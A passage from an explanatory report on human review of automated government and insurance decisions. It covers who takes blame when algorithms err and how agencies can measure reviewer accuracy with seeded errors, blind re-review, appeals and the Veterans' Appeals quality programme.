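The other objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentences unless it changes some of them. If the court didn't trust the score enough to let it change sentences, it had little reason to let judges use it.

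The Dutch case supports this second objection. When members of parliament asked about a discriminatory model, the government could truthfully reply that staff had made every decision, but that didn't answer the complaint about how the model chose people. UnitedHealth's defence also depends on its doctors, though in that case the court has to examine the doctors' role.

### Who takes the blame

M. C. Elish, one of the researchers behind the term "liability sponge", also calls the human operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the nearest person similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it.

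Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

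Senior officials are sometimes blamed too. The Dutch scandal brought down a cabinet, and Michigan reassigned the head of its unemployment agency. But both happened only after years of harm too widespread for any single clerk to have caused. Elish's argument probably fits isolated mistakes better, because an organisation can more easily blame a single wrongful arrest on the detective.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price conclude instead that lawmakers should regulate the person and the machine as one system. They criticise the habit of listing the strengths of people and of machines, then expecting a combination to have both. The combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. For MiDAS, their approach would cover the wage data, the letters to claimants, the time allowed for a reply and the number of staff, as well as whether somebody looked at the file.

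This approach demands more than a rule that just requires a reviewer, but regulators could use it to find the fault. In Michigan, they could have required weekly pay records. In the Netherlands, they could have compared selection rates by nationality and made staff send the missing reminders.

### Approval before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which a government agency must justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. Uses judged unacceptable in themselves, which may include police facial recognition, would be banned however accurate the software became. For other uses, whether the agency could use an algorithm would depend on how much the decision needs human discretion and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

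| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

In the two cells that say "mostly or only people", the agency could add an algorithm only if rigorous research showed a benefit. It would have to test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. It would publish its case, and couldn't start using the system until the public had reviewed and approved it. After that, it would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

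MiDAS would probably have failed early. At its 93% error rate, a test on 20 old cases would have found about 19 false accusations, provided the testers had accurate pay records. The Dutch model could have failed because it used citizenship, even if staff had checked each file perfectly. The proposal covers governments, not private insurers, so it would not apply to nH Predict.

Reviewers sometimes help, so Green's first objection is too sweeping if it means they never do. Green's paper cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together than either did alone when the people were the better judges to begin with. Green's rule would allow for such cases because it requires evidence for each kind of review.

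The proposal also requires more evidence for new software than for existing practice. Agencies rarely have to prove that their staff decide well alone, although about 90% of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. If a Spanish police force had to wait two years for tests of a tool that prevents attacks on women, women would suffer attacks that the tool could have prevented. A small supervised trial would limit that harm and provide evidence from real cases, which laboratory tests can't.

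Green doesn't want to fix poor human oversight by letting the algorithm decide alone. Michigan let an algorithm do so and made thousands of false fraud accusations. In 2015 it decided to have trained staff make every fraud finding. This was an improvement, but staff who still used averaged quarterly wages could keep accusing people of earning money in weeks when they had no job.

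## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

Michigan's unemployment agency penalised people for fraud before it learned how many of its fraud findings were wrong. An organisation can find out sooner if it tests its reviewers while they work.

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, doesn't show whether those changes are correct. Many organisations start with it because it is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers look at all 1,000 daily outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and change 30, a rate of 3%. If all 30 changes correct errors, 20 errors remain. If the reviewers pick the 30 at random, they correct one or two errors and change 28 or 29 correct decisions to wrong ones, so about 77 claims end in the wrong decision.

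The override rate limits the share of the AI's errors that reviewers can catch. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers override 3% of its outputs, they catch at most 60% of its errors. With an override rate of 0.5%, the maximum is 10%. But the organisation needs to know the AI's error rate to calculate this limit, and it can't learn that rate by counting overrides.

### What to write down about an override

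Overrides are more useful when the agency records why they happened. In the 2024 draft of its directive, the Government of Canada proposed that departments document human overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use these records to find and correct problems. *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more detailed. It tells organisations to log each override with its reasons, and to record what reviewers considered when they made their final decisions. It also calls for a way to reopen the decisions of a reviewer who turns out to be a "rogue".

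If 12 of the agency's 30 overrides gave the same reason, such as an employer reporting late, someone could fix the data feed. A senior officer could also recheck all 30 to find out how many were right. But the errors that reviewers missed are among the 970 outputs they left unchanged, which an override log doesn't record.

### Planted errors at the airport

Seeded cases solve this problem because the agency knows where the errors are. Airports use the same idea in a system called threat image projection. Real weapons rarely turn up in luggage, so the system inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners whose monthly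 results fall below a set standard must retrain, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes.

At one European airport, screeners' results on the inserted images predicted their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. This suggests that planted errors can indicate how well reviewers perform outside the test.

The benefits agency could do it like this:

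1. Take an old claim for which somebody has established the right answer, for instance by phoning the employer.
2. Change the names and dates, and attach a wrong AI output of a kind the system really produces.
3. Put the claim into the ordinary queue at a random time and in the usual format.
4. Record the reviewer's decision, and stop the case before any letter or payment goes out.
5. Tell the reviewer the right answer.

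Suppose the agency plants 60 errors in a month and reviewers catch 42, a catch rate of 70%. Another 60 cases would probably give a slightly different result. The usual margin of error is about 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60), or 12 percentage points, and a method better suited to small samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 80%. Reviewers are therefore probably catching between 20 and 28 of the 35 real errors among the 200 claims they see each day. To halve the margin, the agency would have to plant four times as many errors.

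The agency should plant correct outputs too, since a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every error. If reviewers wrongly change 3 of 100 correct outputs, the false overturn rate is 3%, with an interval of about 1% to 8.5%. Even with a catch rate of only 57%, reviewers of these 200 claims would do more good than harm if their false overturn rate were below about 12%. The whole interval is below that threshold, so the agency can be fairly confident that its review helps, provided the seeded cases resemble the real ones.

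### Are the planted cases realistic?

Inserted test images may not be realistic. Screeners who assessed a sample of them for Riz à Porta and colleagues found visible artefacts in 24% and thought 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. A screener who spots a pasted-in gun by the odd edges around it might still miss a real gun in a bag.

A reviewer can recognise a planted benefits claim if they phone the invented employer and nobody answers. The agency could have a colleague take these calls, or plant only errors that the documents in the file reveal. The second option takes less work, but it wouldn't test whether reviewers make the kind of phone call that the hotel cleaner needed.

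The mix of planted errors also affects the measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers caught 27 of 30 obvious planted errors and 15 of 30 subtle ones, or 70% overall. If 80% of the AI's real errors are subtle, the catch rate in ordinary work is closer to 58%. The test also can't measure how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Seeding can also change how reviewers behave. People miss more errors when errors are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that test items mixed in with ordinary ones can help them find rare targets. At the agency, the effect would be small for now. Reviewers see about 4,000 claims a month, of which 700 contain an error, so adding 60 seeded claims would raise the share with errors from 17.5% to 18.7%. If a better AI made only 40 errors in those 4,000 claims, the same 60 would raise the share from 1% to 2.5%.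 Reviewers might then catch more real errors, but the measured catch rate would overstate how many they catch in months without seeding. The agency should therefore seed continuously instead of running one test week a year.

### Seven cases per reviewer

One month's results are too noisy to rank reviewers, though managers will be tempted to use them that way. If each of the nine reviewers gets seven planted errors a month, someone whose true catch rate is 70% will catch three or fewer about 13% of the time. If all nine are equally good, the chance that at least one of them does that badly in a given month is 70%. A rule that sent anyone who missed more than half to retraining would mostly select reviewers who had been unlucky.

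At the European airport, a screener's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 test images, provided the images were hard enough. At seven test cases a month, the agency would need more than a year to reach that number. Until then, it can use the monthly figure to assess the team and the individual cases to train reviewers. It should also tell reviewers that it plants cases, though not which ones, and account for the time these take. Sixty cases at 15 minutes each take 15 hours, and reviewers shouldn't look slow because they spent time on invented claims.

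The ICO suggests a related exercise, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives deliberately misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. This tests whether reviewers stick to a sound judgement under pressure. The exercise could easily feel like a trap to reviewers, which is another reason to announce such tests in advance.

### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second reviewer decides a random sample of real claims without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. Using real claims makes the test as realistic as possible, but nobody knows the right answers beforehand. When the two reviewers disagree, either could be wrong, and measures of agreement such as kappa can't show which, so somebody has to investigate further.

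The second reviewer's findings can be used to estimate how many errors both people missed. Suppose the agency re-reviews one day's 200 claims, which takes about 50 hours. After an investigation of every disagreement, it turns out that the first reviewers had corrected 21 of the AI's errors and the second reviewers had avoided 20, with 12 in common:

estimated catch rate = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

estimated total errors = 21 ÷ 0.6 = 35

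Together they found 21 + 20 − 12 = 29 errors, so about six went undetected. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is right only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the reviewers had 16 errors in common instead of 12, perhaps because both trust the same tax records, the estimated catch rate would be 80% and the estimated total only 26. Blind re-review therefore tends to make reviewers look better than they are, unless the second reviewer gathers fresh evidence.

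The sample can mislead too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that the office that decides American veterans' first claims sampled the same number from every regional office and didn't adjust for their different workloads. Suppose a large office handles 800 claims a day with 90% accuracy and a small one handles 200 with 98%. Equal samples from each give an average of 94%, but the accuracy across all the claims is 91.6%. The sample of veterans' claims also included too few that had moved between offices, which had been decided less accurately in the past.

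*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report on how American agencies check their own decisions, recommends that agencies check a random selection of cases, plus extra cases from areas where they suspect problems. It also recommends checking the work of the people who do these checks, because pressure to report good figures can make a standard more lenient without anybody formally changing it. Where possible, it favours checking a decision before it takes effect, partly because the reviewer still remembers the case.

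### Appeals and claims decided without AI

Appeals cost the agency nothing extra to collect, and an independent body decides whether the original decision was right. But, as with the insurers' figures, people choose what to appeal, so wrongful payments hardly ever come up. Many people with good cases also lack a lawyer or the energy to continue. An appeal can take years, and the reviewer may have left by then.

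Appeals are better for finding a particular problem than for estimating an error rate. If one reviewer or one type of income accounts for a disproportionate share of successful appeals, the agency knows where to look, but it still has to act on what it finds. According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, the US Social Security Administration had learned by the early 2000s that courts and its own appeals body kept returning disability decisions for largely the same reasons, and that these returns had done little to change its judges' behaviour.

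None of these methods shows whether people and AI together do better than either alone, a result Gaube and colleagues call "synergy". To test for it, the agency could randomly select some claims on which to record the AI's output but hide it from reviewers. It could then check the answers thoroughly and compare the AI alone, reviewers alone and reviewers with AI.

The agency has to choose at random which claims are reviewed without the AI's output. If managers hide the output only on difficult claims, the AI will look more helpful than it is. It may also look too helpful if reviewers have relied on it for years and are out of practice. Reviewers who know they are in a test may take unusual care. The comparison also needs many claims. If reviewers get 15% wrong alone and 10% wrong with AI, the agency needs about 680 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant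 result.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A quality check can produce a reassuring number without improving decisions, as happened at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals, mostly over disability benefits. Its quality programme checked the work of human judges rather than an AI, but any organisation that checks its reviewers could make the same mistakes.

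The board randomly chose 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the decision before the board issued it. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) followed nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Because the board chose the drafts at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in other ways, and any later difference between them would be due to the review.

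The review had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed to the next court about as often whether or not the lawyers had checked the decision, and the court overturned or sent back about as many decisions in either case. The estimates were precise, so a large benefit would have been visible.

Meanwhile, the board was telling Congress and the public that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). The figure came from the same lawyers, who were lenient about what counted as an error. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the lawyers identified inadequate reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the lawyers had passed as error-free, the court reversed or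 returned about three-quarters of them.

That share covers only appealed decisions, which were presumably more doubtful than the rest, and a judge who has explained a refusal badly may refuse again with better reasons. The comparison between randomly chosen groups avoids that difficulty, so it is the stronger evidence against the programme.

A lenient standard also limits what a review can achieve. If lawyers flag 6% of drafts, judges can improve at most 6% of them, even if they follow every memo. Each error the lawyers flagged also lowered the accuracy figure. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because reporting high accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the board used the programme to placate Congress. David Ames, who had run the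 quality office, told Stanford News that its lawyers were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

The definition of an error can also make an accuracy figure too low. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) found that the board was understating its accuracy.

Later evidence suggests that the problems continued. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, reported that the board's lawyers counted only "undebatable" errors when they checked draft decisions. In 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the board's newer appeals process, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. But from 2019 to 2022, the court fully or partly returned more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. The board replied that the court rarely reversed its decisions outright, and that most returns concerned the adequacy of its explanations, a standard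 it considered subjective. That may explain part of the gap between the two rates. However, the board had lost the original error data for two of four years, and it didn't check whether judges corrected the errors its lawyers had found.

### A scorecard for speed and quality

The board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018. Anyone who compared those figures would have thought it had become much faster without harming veterans. Measuring speed and quality together works only if the quality test can detect poor decisions.

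The benefits agency could use these pairs:

| Speed measure | Quality measure | If speed improves and quality falls |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per review | Catch rate and false overturn rate on seeded cases | Reviews may be too short |
| Share of requests finished on time, counting overdue open ones as late | Error rate in a blind re-review of finished requests | Reviewers may be guessing to meet the deadline |
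| Claims finished per reviewer | Share of that reviewer's decisions that a thorough check confirms | The reviewer may be skipping phone calls |
| Age of the oldest open cases | Error rate among claims that needed outside evidence | Reviewers may be closing old cases before the evidence arrives |

Small changes in the quality column may be due to chance. Suppose the average review time falls from 15 minutes to 11, and the number of planted errors that reviewers catch falls from 42 of 60 to 36 of 60. A difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if reviewers' ability to catch errors had not changed. If reviewers had caught the same shares, 70% and then 60%, of 180 planted errors each time, a difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 5% of the time.

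The ICO recommends a written test plan that sets out the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable margin. It also suggests a fallback, such as returning to manual checks, in case the results are unacceptable. An organisation might decide in advance that if reviewers catch fewer than 55% of errors over three months, it will give them more time for each review or a smaller caseload. Whoever calculates that rate should not report to the manager responsible for meeting the deadlines.
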